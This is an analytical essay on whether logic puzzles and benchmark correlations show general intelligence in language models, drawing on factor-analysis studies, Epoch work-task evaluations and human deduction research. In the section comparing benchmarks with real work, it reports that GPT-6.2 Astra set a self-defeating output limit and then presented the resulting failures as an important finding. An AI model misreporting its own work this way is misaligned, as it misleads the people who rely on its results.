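*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers the best evidence that accumulated errors matter. It describes a test in which models had to give the first moves of a ten-disc solution, with the discs labelled in random order so that a memorised list would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, just as in the Apple experiment. The curve matched what small random errors would produce, without any sudden loss of the ability to reason. This fit doesn't exclude other causes, but it means that a collapse in accuracy is not, on its own, evidence of such a loss.

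In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy again dropped abruptly beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%, and gains on one type of puzzle didn't carry over to others. They had predicted that accuracy would decline gradually if a model was reasoning and collapse if it was only matching patterns, so they took the sudden drops as a sign of pattern matching. But their discussion of the Tower of Hanoi gives the chance of solving a puzzle with n disks as roughly p to the power of 2ⁿ − 1, where p is the chance of getting one move right. That formula produces a sharp collapse for any solver that sometimes makes a wrong move, whether or not it is reasoning. The finding that gains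 didn't carry over between puzzles is better evidence for their conclusion.

A more informative test would record what kind of mistake the model made. In *LEAD* (2026), models are given the best strategy and must write down each move and the resulting position. A tester can then distinguish a model that picks the wrong move from one that picks the right move but loses track of the discs. People often lose track too, and pen and paper would prevent most of those errors. Repeatedly choosing the wrong move despite having the strategy would be much stronger evidence against understanding.

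None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. The older models' failure at eight discs mainly shows that they could not reliably carry out a long routine in a single answer. That is enough to disqualify them under Marcus's definition of AGI, but it is weak evidence that they lack human-like intelligence, because a person without notes would probably fail too.

### Easy questions in words and pictures

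Short questions avoid most of the difficulties with the Tower of Hanoi, since neither a long solution nor a word limit can explain a wrong answer. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina et al., 2024) made one such question famous: if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does each brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also a sister to her brothers. Many leading models of the time answered two, often with a confident explanation. They could also get the question right with one set of numbers and wrong with another.

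This question was a better example of the critics' argument than the Tower of Hanoi because it was short, most adults could answer it, and the models' mistake was in working out the family relationships. But it tested models from 2024, and newer ones do far better on questions of this kind. On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 multiple-choice questions that rely on everyday reasoning or contain a trick, nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The benchmark's website has since crossed out its claim that people outperform every model it tested.

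The most careful recent test of easy questions is Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which contains 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the exam is also a kind of perturbation test.

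Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models in November 2026. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 86%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. When a single success was enough for a group, all five scored 100%, so their mistakes on this exam were lapses in something they could do rather than a complete lack of ability. Some of the other models were far less consistent.

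Independent errors would explain much of the drop from about 97% to 86%, since a model that is right 97% of the time would have only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row. These errors are easy to forgive in a conversation but matter a lot in longer work, where they accumulate.

The exam was also designed to find failures. Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong in four tries, and they kept only questions on which a mistake would look absurd. This is a sensible way to study weaknesses, but the scores therefore understate how well models do on easy questions in general. Examples from social media have the same selection problem, though the researchers state their method and report the successes too.

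Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, that 31% of errors involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and that 23% involved miscounting objects. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these mistakes than with text. As with ARC-AGI's coloured grids, a model that misperceives an image may still reason well, so most of these errors are weak evidence about its ability to deduce. They are still evidence against general intelligence if the definition includes sight.

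*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reports results on a harder visual test, whose 85 problems require looking over an image step by step, for example to count the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved nine of the problems, or 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of task, so occasional slips can't explain its failures. Newer models may well do better, but the critics' argument needs results like this one, which shows a large and consistent gap between people and models on tasks that nearly everyone can do.

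### Advanced mathematics and easy mistakes

On 20 November 2026, four days before Google DeepMind published its exam, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Kelly and colleagues mention Alpöge's work as an example of AI's "jagged frontier", meaning that systems can do extremely difficult things but still fail at some trivial ones.

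On one reading, this shows that failing at easy tasks doesn't limit what a system can do elsewhere. Marcus wrote in 2025 that nobody was going to "solve physics" with systems that couldn't manage the Tower of Hanoi. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about 17 months later. It isn't a theory of physics, but Marcus's reasoning would lead us to think that this sort of achievement was far away.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Marcus, because the Claude of November 2026 is not the Claude that failed at eight discs. The developers may have fixed the weakness first, and the mathematics may have followed. The visual failures are a better test of this reading, since Claude Fable 5 solved only three of the 85 problems in July, a few months before the proof. But a different version of Claude may have worked on the proof. The dates do show that one model's failure is a poor guide to what its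 successors will be able to do.

Feedback also helps explain why a system might prove a famous theorem and still slip on a long list of moves. Lean rejects any invalid step, so the model can try again until the step is right. A model that got one line in every thousand wrong would make about 17,000 mistakes in a proof of that length, but Lean would catch them all. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, nothing told the model that it had made an illegal move, and the first mistake ended the attempt, so the same error rate could make it fail. Alpöge also guided the approach to the proof, which was another source of correction. Failing an easy puzzle without feedback is therefore weak evidence about what a system can do with feedback.

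On the opposite reading, a system with uneven abilities doesn't count as generally intelligent. We call people generally intelligent partly because we can infer one ability from another. Someone who can prove a deep theorem can almost certainly count coffee mugs, so nobody bothers to check. If that inference fails for AI systems, they lack an important feature of human intelligence, however impressive their best work is. An employer who can't tell which easy tasks a system will get wrong has to check its work on all of them.

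This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it undermines part of the case for puzzles. If a model's abilities are so uneven that success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success at counting, then failure at counting doesn't imply weakness in mathematics either. A critic who says the system isn't general for this reason can't also use the failed puzzle to predict that it will struggle with science, law or programming, because that prediction relies on a connection between abilities that the critic has denied.

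It also leaves open how much unevenness is too much. A blind person would fail every visual problem in these tests but can still be generally intelligent, so a definition has to say which abilities are essential and how strong they must be. With Hendrycks and colleagues' weights, a complete failure at deduction would hardly affect the total. Even if the domain scores were combined by a geometric mean, the total wouldn't fall to zero, because deduction is only part of one domain. Under the learning-efficiency definition, a first failure matters less than whether the system learns from it. A system that gets the sibling question wrong, sees one correction and never makes that mistake again with other families has shown the kind of learning Chollet cares about.

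The first of these readings is better supported as a claim about what AI systems can achieve, while the second is mostly a decision about what to call them. Failures on easy puzzles are still good evidence about reliability if they persist when the tester changes the wording, provides clear input, allows notes and tools, and confirms that the puzzle has a solution. Few of the famous examples have passed all these checks, though the sibling question came closer than the Tower of Hanoi.

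When a new model solves a puzzle that the old one failed, critics who count failures but not successes can say that passing proves little and look for another puzzle. With enough searching they will probably find one, and they can repeat this as long as the system makes any mistakes. A critic could avoid this problem by publishing a generator for simple puzzles before the next model comes out, along with how often a general system should solve them and a commitment to drop the objection if the model reaches that rate.

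## Whether puzzle scores track other abilities across models

A puzzle score is evidence about a model's ability in science or programming only if models that do better on puzzles also tend to do better in those fields. Researchers who gave many models many tests found that models that score well on one test tend to score well on most others, but some logic puzzles fit this pattern much better than others.

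### How a table of scores becomes a loading

Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. They then use factor analysis to look for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced those correlations. According to *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), models take the place of people in this use of the method, but the analogy is mathematical and implies nothing about how models think.

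With one factor, and with all scores rescaled to have the same average and spread, the assumption is that

score on a test = loading × g + everything specific to that test

Here g is the model's position on the factor, and the last term includes luck. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so we can calculate the loadings from the correlations.

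Suppose zebra puzzles correlate at 0.72 with coding and 0.27 with spotting sarcasm, and coding correlates at 0.24 with spotting sarcasm. The loading for zebra puzzles is then √(0.72 × 0.27 / 0.24), or 0.9. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for.

| Test | Loading | Shared with the factor | Specific to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles | 0.9 | 81% | 19% |
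| Coding | 0.8 | 64% | 36% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 0.3 | 9% | 91% |

In this invented example, a model's zebra score would be a good guide to its position on the factor, but its sarcasm score would be almost useless. Across the three tests, the factor accounts for an average of 51% of the variance in each test.

Real studies need more than three tests, because a single factor can nearly always fit three positive correlations. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. In one, which it calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards, every benchmark measures a separate, uncorrelated ability. In the other, a single factor accounts for everything the benchmarks share.

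A loading also depends on which other tests are in the table. If nine out of ten are mathematics tests, the "general" factor will be mostly mathematical, and a puzzle with a low loading may just be unlike mathematics. The results also depend on the method. Some researchers use principal component analysis, which doesn't separate out the part of a score that is specific to one test. In the three-test example, the first component would then account for 62% of the variance instead of 51%.

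### The general factor in language models

In an early study of 29 models and 27 tasks, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors instead of one. They named these comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Tasks they had labelled as deductive reasoning fell under comprehension, while mathematics problems fell under reasoning. The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models, so this grouping may not be reliable, but it is a tentative sign that deduction tests don't necessarily belong with other reasoning tests.

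Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample from a public leaderboard. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They tried to sort the tests into abilities taken from CHC theory, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The structure that fit had one factor on which every test loaded strongly, with an average loading of 0.81, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

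Even so, Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" for the models. In people, an achievement test measures what someone has learned, such as French vocabulary, while an intelligence test is supposed to measure how well they cope with something new. *Defining Intelligence* similarly argues that the way developers train and test AI systems can be expected to produce achievement or expertise instead of intelligence. The distinction is sensible, but the leaderboard was poorly suited to detecting fluid reasoning because most of its tests covered academic knowledge. A strong general factor among such tests doesn't establish whether scores on a new logic puzzle would reflect the same factor.

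More recent studies have also found a dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that every loading was above 0.76. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, though its main analysis uses three.

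| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of all variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which tends to give higher figures, and his models ranged from weak ones released in 2023 to much stronger ones released later.

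Krakauer also examined how the general factor changed over time, using four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. He suggests that models became more specialised as developers began to train them to reason at length and use tools. That may be right, but four models on four tests are too few to distinguish a real change from chance, as he acknowledges. The earlier drop also rests on small groups.

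Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks, because his method tends to produce negative correlations on its own. When he removed the general component from five tests, most of the remaining correlations were negative, which he takes to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the tests had almost equal loadings on that component, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, and if some are positive, others have to be negative. The average correlation between the remainders should be about −1/4 even without trade-offs, and Krakauer found −0.24.

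Haznitrama and colleagues' own tests, which include a version of Raven's matrices, are closer to puzzles. Scores on the picture version of the matrices correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, but at only 0.09 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. The study tested too few models to establish that this classic intelligence test is almost unrelated to general capability in models. The 0.87 figure comes from six models, and the researchers tested only ten in all. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7.

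In the same study, the answer format changed how three models ranked. On a text version of the matrices, GPT-5 scored 54% when it chose from eight options and 60.5% when it had to write the answer itself. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 38.5%, and Grok 4 Fast fell from 69% to 55.5%. GPT-5 went from last of the three to first on the same items, so a correlation between this test and another could change with the format alone.

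### Two logic puzzles that behave differently

None of Krakauer's tests was a logic puzzle. Better evidence comes from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis on 4,395 openly available models. They ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Kearns used the models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which language models had not beaten the average human rater when researchers compiled it. Several are logic problems, and others involve spotting sarcasm, recommending films or choosing the funniest misspelling of a band's name.

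The average rank correlation between tasks, which compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores, was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between questions about a table of penguins and questions about coloured objects, both of which involve looking up details in a list. For each task, Kearns then fitted a curve that predicted scores from the number of parameters, and subtracted the predictions from the actual scores. The average correlation between the remainders was 0.48.

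These correlations are substantial but leave a lot of room for error. If one score correlates at 0.64 with another, knowing the first reduces the typical error in predicting the second by about 23%. At 0.48, the reduction is about 12%.

Two of the tasks closely resemble the puzzles people use to test chatbots. In Logical Deduction, the model has to put up to seven objects in order, much like a zebra puzzle with only one kind of attribute. For example, if Eve finished above Amy in a golf tournament and Eli finished below Amy, then Eli came last.

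Web of Lies resembles Knights and Knaves. In one item, Fidel is known to be truthful. Jerry vouches for Fidel's honesty, and Vina vouches for Jerry's. Millicent then calls Vina a liar, and Raymond calls Millicent a liar. The model has to decide whether Raymond tells the truth. He does, because Jerry and Vina tell the truth and Millicent lies. Unlike in most Knights and Knaves puzzles, the solver is told whether the first person tells the truth, so it can work along the chain without testing different cases.

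Kearns tested how well he could predict models' scores on each task from their scores on the others. For each task, he used the other 18 tasks and model size to estimate five factors. He then fitted the relationship between those factors and scores on the task, using only the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and used the fit to predict the scores of the top 20%. The errors below are averages of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, so smaller is better.

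| | Logical Deduction | Web of Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 750 | 250 |
| Answer options | Up to 7 | 2 |
| Error in fitting, from size alone | 0.945 | 0.556 |
| Error in fitting, from size and other tasks | 0.147 | 0.477 |
| Error for the top fifth, from size alone | 1.326 | 7.084 |
| Error for the top fifth, from size and other tasks | 0.096 | 4.835 |

Adding the other tasks reduced the fitting error by 84% for Logical Deduction but only 14% for Web of Lies, where the predictions for the best models were very poor. The lowest correlation between any two tasks in the study was 0.11, between Web of Lies and a task about whether sentences about sport are plausible. These two tasks seem unrelated, but most other pairs of seemingly unrelated tasks had much higher correlations.

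The comparison isn't entirely fair to Web of Lies. It has 250 two-choice questions, so a model that guesses will average 50%, and luck alone will often move its score by three points or more. If many weak models are guessing, much of the difference between their scores is noise, which their other abilities can't predict. Logical Deduction has three times as many questions and is harder to guess.

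Kearns also transformed the scores before making the predictions. Apart from some constants, the transformed score is

ln[(score − guessing rate) / (1 − score)]

For a two-choice task, this makes the step from 51% to 55% about twice as large as the step from 55% to 60%, so it magnifies noise near the guessing rate. It is undefined for a model that scores 50% or less, so those scores need special treatment. The errors in the table are therefore not in percentage points, and comparing methods within a column is safer than comparing the two tasks directly. Predicting only the top fifth is also a hard test for any task that correlates weakly with the rest, because it selects the models that did unexpectedly well.

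But the format can't be the whole explanation, because evaluating expressions such as "not (not not True)" is also a two-choice task with 250 questions, and its error for the top fifth was only 0.206. Another possible explanation is that Web of Lies scores stay low for a long time and then rise suddenly. The leaderboard took the option to which a model assigned the highest probability, so the models didn't write out their working. In a chain of four steps, one mistake reverses the answer and a second reverses it back. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would answer 56% of such questions correctly, barely better than guessing. At 95% per step, it would answer 83% correctly. Scores on tasks that reward gradual improvement would be poor predictors of when that jump happens.

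The term "logic puzzle" covers several kinds of test. In Kearns's preferred analysis, the tasks that most people would call logical are spread over three large factors. Evaluating true-or-false expressions loads mainly on the same factor as counting and reading dates. Logical Deduction and spotting invalid arguments load moderately on a second factor, which is most important for sarcasm and humour. Keeping track of objects as people swap them loads on a third, which appears mostly in the largest models. A benchmark builder could publish results from either ordering puzzles or chains of liars as "logical reasoning", although ordering puzzles are a good guide to performance on the other tasks and chains of liars are a poor one.

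The good result for Logical Deduction has limits too. All 19 tasks were multiple-choice questions from the same collection, so their scores may be related partly because they all draw on skill with that format. Kearns points out that the tasks are contrived and don't resemble real situations. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, and its creators said it didn't assess newer reasoning and agentic abilities.

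### Size, training data and saturation

Model size could create correlations between tests, just as age makes shoe size correlate with vocabulary among schoolchildren. Suppose size accounts for 30% of the variation in each of two tests that correlate at 0.64. Controlling for size leaves a correlation of (0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.49, close to the average Kearns found.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis of his data, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In his preferred analysis, which includes size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that adding size showed that the dominant factor was an illusion.

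But his own results show that the curve broke up the dominant factor and that adding size made hardly any difference. When he used the curve but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. Size also accounted for only 47% of the variation in his dominant factor, and 25% in Ilić and Gignac's. Size is clearly important, but these results don't show that the general factor is only size.

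Whether to control for model size is also debatable. If being larger makes models reason better, controlling for size also removes some of the real difference in ability. The right choice depends on how people will use the score. A correlation that comes entirely from size would still help someone choose between a tiny model and a huge one, but not between two models of the same size, which is closer to the choice that most buyers of leading models face.

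Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so a model trained on more of it will have seen more puzzles, mathematics and code. Krakauer adds that developers know the popular benchmarks and work to improve their models' scores on them. Training a model on puzzles, mathematics and programming together could improve its scores on all three through separate skills, and factor analysis would still show a strong common factor.

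Related models make this problem worse. Many models on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of a few originals, so Kearns's 4,395 models provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would. Ilić and Gignac removed most of their sample partly for this reason.

Progress over time has a similar effect to size, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer removed this trend by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing what was left. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So the general factor is weaker than it first appears, but it doesn't come only from differences between old and new models.

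Size, shared data and progress can all make correlations too high, but saturation usually makes them too low because it reduces the variation in scores. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 across models of every level. If scores on one test vary only a quarter as much among the best models, the correlation within that group will be about 0.32, even though the underlying relationship is the same. Three leading models tied on ARC-AGI-1, so their scores on it can't show whether the model that is best at finding rules is also the best at anything else.

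Saturation may also explain part of the decline in correlations that Krakauer reports. By late 2024, scores on several of his four tests were close to the maximum, so small differences between models would have reflected luck and question wording more than ability. This could have lowered the correlations even if the models had not become more specialised.

### From benchmarks to real work

All these studies compare tests with other tests, including the benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues call "real-world" tasks. Even a perfect correlation between two tests would not show whether either one predicts how well a model does a job.

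The research group Epoch AI has compared benchmark results with practical work more directly. It combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index, and it also gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. People grade the models' work by the standards they would apply to an employee. Work that scores 65% meets 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would still reject it or send it back for revision.

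*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models, none of which met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. If two models with nearly the same average over many benchmarks can differ this much at work, a score on one kind of puzzle is unlikely to predict performance at work precisely.

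An overall index can also hide differences that matter for a particular job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

The evidence from work tasks is still thin. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that those two models tied at 65% on these tasks. That round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average gap across 11 tasks is about 17 points either way, as large as the gap Hong found in November.

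The ranking of models also depends on the kind of work tested. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but considered it bad at software engineering. A puzzle score could therefore predict performance well in one kind of work and badly in another, so asking whether it predicts "real work" makes little sense without specifying the kind.

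Hong and colleagues give some reasons to expect a gap between how models perform on puzzles and how they perform at work. They found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks requiring judgement, and logic puzzles are about as clearly defined as a task can be. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. It had failed to question the set-up, and a well-made puzzle never requires a solver to do that.

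### Testing puzzles against work

None of these studies compares puzzle scores with graded samples of real work. Kearns and the others compare benchmarks with one another, and Epoch compares work with a broad index. A study that did would need fresh puzzles, a varied set of jobs and many more models than Epoch has tested.

Six models would be far too few to show whether puzzle scores track other abilities. If the measured correlation were 0.5, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from −0.52 to 0.93. With 60 models, the range would be 0.28 to 0.67. The models should come from as many developers as possible, with no more than one or two from each family, because altered copies of the same model add little information. Some should be open models of known size, so that researchers can check how much of the correlation depends on size.

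The puzzles should include several types, such as zebra puzzles, Knights and Knaves, syllogisms and ordering problems, with a separate score for each. A generator should produce new puzzles for the study, in a range of sizes chosen so that most models score between about 20% and 80%. Models should write their answers instead of choosing between two options, and all should have the same length limits and tool access.

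Employers in several fields should supply perhaps 100 tasks. Some should resemble puzzles, such as drawing up a staff rota that satisfies a list of rules, and others should be unlike puzzles, such as editing an article or deciding which of two customer complaints is more urgent. Some of the completed work should come from human employees, and two experienced people should grade each piece without knowing who or what produced it.

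This would be expensive but possible. If every model did every task, graders would make 12,000 assessments, which would take 6,000 hours at half an hour each. Giving each model a random 30 of the 100 tasks would cut that to 1,800 hours.

The researchers should publish their predictions before they collect results. If puzzles measure a narrow skill in applying rules, puzzle scores should predict performance on the rotas much better than performance on the editing. If puzzles measure general reasoning, the scores should predict both fairly well, including among models of similar size and age.

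Anyone using the puzzles should also check whether they add information beyond other benchmarks. Suppose puzzle scores correlate at 0.6 with the quality of work, a general index correlates at 0.7 with it, and the two correlate at 0.8 with each other. The index alone would account for 49.0% of the variation in quality, and the index and the puzzles together for 49.4%. Someone who already had the index would therefore gain almost nothing from the puzzles, despite their 0.6 correlation with quality.

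Finally, the researchers should repeat the study with models released after publication, in case developers have started to train for the puzzles.

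## Whether evidence from human testing applies to machines

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how deductive tests relate to general ability in people. If such tests measure general ability well in people, that might be a reason to trust them in AI systems too. But the human evidence would have to be strong and apply to systems very unlike people.

### Deductive tests in people

Carroll's survey, which provides the broadest evidence, placed deduction under fluid reasoning. In *Intelligence*, Wilhelm and Schroeders advise anyone who can use only one task to choose a fluid reasoning task, because fluid reasoning is the broad ability most closely related to the general factor. Deductive puzzles qualify, but inductive tests are a better choice because they correlate better with other kinds of reasoning test.

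*Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* reanalyses some of the same data with newer methods. It concludes that Carroll probably identified too many broad abilities, and that almost all of them add little to what general intelligence explains. If so, the middle layer of CHC theory matters less than it seems, and a reasoning test reflects the general factor more directly. Much of the variation in people's scores could still be specific to the test.

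The correlations for individual deductive tests are moderate. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave university students syllogisms in which logic conflicted with common knowledge. One was "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales walk", which is valid although its conclusion is false. The students' scores correlated at 0.47 with their results on the SAT, an American college admission test closely related to *g*. In another experiment, with over 500 students, the correlation was 0.41. Syllogism scores therefore accounted for about 22% and 17% of the variation in SAT results. The correlations would probably be higher in the general population, because university students differ less in ability.

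The larger experiment included six other tests of reasoning and judgement. One measured whether students would trust a large survey of car owners or a friend's emotional story about one car. No single test correlated with the SAT at more than 0.41, but all seven combined correlated at 0.55. A mixture of tasks was a better guide to general ability than syllogisms alone.

### The Wason selection task

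The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known deductive test in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, and are told that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are then given the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other, and asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The answer is A and 7. The A breaks the rule if it doesn't have a 3 behind it, and the 7 breaks the rule if it has an A behind it. Nothing behind the 3 could break the rule, because the rule allows other letters to have a 3 as well. Typically, fewer than 10% of people get this right. Most choose A and 3, or only A.

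People do much better when the rule concerns a familiar social situation, although the logic is the same. If the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, and the cards describe a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, most people see that they have to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. In one of Stanovich and West's studies, 67% of students solved a beer problem, but 8% solved a problem about destinations that involved no social rule.

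This is a content effect, in which the subject of a problem changes how well people reason about it even when the logic stays the same. It complicates the claim that puzzles measure pure reasoning, since the same person can seem to have an ability or lack it depending on the wording. Some researchers also doubt that choosing A and 3 is a mistake. People may treat the rule as a hypothesis about cards in general and look for informative examples, and turning over the 3 is a sensible way to do that. But students who gave the standard answer to the destination problem scored an average of 75 points higher on the SAT than those who made the equivalent of the A-and-3 choice. The stronger students, at least, seem to have understood the task as Wason intended.

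Researchers disagree about whether familiar content also makes the task a worse measure of general ability. Students who solved Stanovich and West's destination problem averaged 83 SAT points more than those who failed it. The gap was 36 points for the beer problem and, for a problem about shop managers approving large sales, 9 points, which could easily be chance. These results suggest that general ability matters mostly when the content is unfamiliar.

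In *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content*, Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) found otherwise. They gave 70 problems to 112 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England. The cards in each problem appeared one at a time, and students had four seconds to decide about each card. The researchers estimated *g* from six other measures, including Raven's matrices, mental rotation and working memory.

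| Type of rule | Example | Correlation with *g* | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Diet soda must be in a purple container | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Precaution | Cold-water surfers must wear a wetsuit | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Social exchange | Anyone who borrows my motorcycle must wash it | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Reliability is how consistently people perform across problems of the same type. An unreliable test can't correlate strongly with anything, because much of the variation in its scores is noise. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates the correlation for a perfectly reliable test. The estimates for the three types are 0.36, 0.44 and 0.51. Noise therefore explains part of the difference between the types, and Kaufman and colleagues think it explains most of it. Their study is better evidence on this point than comparisons based on one problem of each type.

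Students' overall accuracy correlated with *g* at 0.45. Knowing someone's score would reduce the typical error in estimating their general ability by about 11%. That is useful in a large study but doesn't help much in judging one person. People who treat a solved puzzle as a sign of intelligence are relying on this kind of correlation, usually without knowing it.

### The end of the logic games

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT), used for admission to American law schools, offers a rare chance to see whether logic puzzles improve predictions of real performance. The test used to have an analytical reasoning section, better known as the "logic games". A typical game might ask the test-taker to schedule seven speakers under conditions such as "Kim speaks before Lee", much like a zebra puzzle. In August 2024, the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the test, replaced the games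 with a second section of logical reasoning, in which people analyse short written arguments.

LSAC's *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT* gives scores with and without the logic games for 218,243 test-takers. On a scale from 120 to 180, the average was 150.82 with the games and 150.83 without them. The similar averages show little, because two tests can have the same average and still rank people very differently. The correlation with first-year law school grades is more important, and it changed by less than 0.01.

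The games therefore added almost nothing to the rest of the test as a predictor of grades, but they may still have predicted grades by themselves. For example, if the rest of the test correlates at 0.6 with grades and at 0.8 with the games, the games could correlate at 0.48 with grades (0.6 × 0.8) purely through what they share with the rest of the test. Dropping them would then make the test no worse at predicting grades. In its announcement, LSAC gave no figure for the games alone, but it said that the logical reasoning questions already tested deduction. The games may therefore have been redundant because they measured something useful that the test covered elsewhere.

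LSAC dropped the games because of an accessibility complaint, not because they predicted poorly. Two blind people had argued that the section put them at a disadvantage because they couldn't draw diagrams, and LSAC settled with them in 2019. Not all blind test-takers shared the concern, but LSAC agreed to look for alternatives. According to its *Changes Coming to the LSAT in 2024* (2023), LSAC tested a redesigned games section in two large field studies in 2022. It chose extra logical reasoning questions instead because they addressed the complaint and hardly affected overall scores.

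Scores also stayed stable after the change. LSAC's *Crunching the Numbers on the New LSAT Format* (2024) reports that the average for first-time test-takers in August 2024 was within 0.04 points of the previous August's. This is weaker evidence than the correlation with grades, because LSAC adjusts scores to keep different versions of the test comparable.

At least one law school preferred the new format for another reason. In ABA Journal's *LSAT scraps 'logic games' section, adds more logical reasoning*, Steven Freedman of the University of Kansas says that logical reasoning questions are closer to the textual analysis that law schools teach. This judgement about content validity is plausible, because lawyers spend much more time on badly written arguments than on completely stated rules.

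### When a score means the same thing in two groups

The complaint about diagrams illustrates a problem that also affects comparisons between people and AI systems. If two people are equally good at deduction but only one can draw a diagram, that person will probably score higher. A test has *measurement invariance* when people of equal ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. We can normally expect this only if we have reason to think the same processes produce the scores in both groups.

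A simple model shows what can go wrong:

expected score = baseline + slope × ability

Suppose the baseline score on a puzzle test is 30 for people and 50 for language models, because the models have practised similar puzzles, and each unit of ability adds 10 points for both. A person with an ability of 4 (30 + 10 × 4) and a model with an ability of 2 (50 + 10 × 2) would both score 70, so their equal scores would not show equal ability.

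A difference in slope is worse, because if the slope for models were close to zero, the test would barely measure the ability in models, however well it worked in people. The slope corresponds here to a loading in factor analysis, so anyone who applies a loading from human research to models is assuming that the slopes are equal.

Researchers can look for such problems by giving people and models the same items. If item A is easier than item B for people but harder for models, at least one of the items works differently in the two groups. But this check can miss a difference that affects every item equally. If practice made all zebra puzzles easier for models by the same amount, the order of difficulty would stay the same and the models would look more able.

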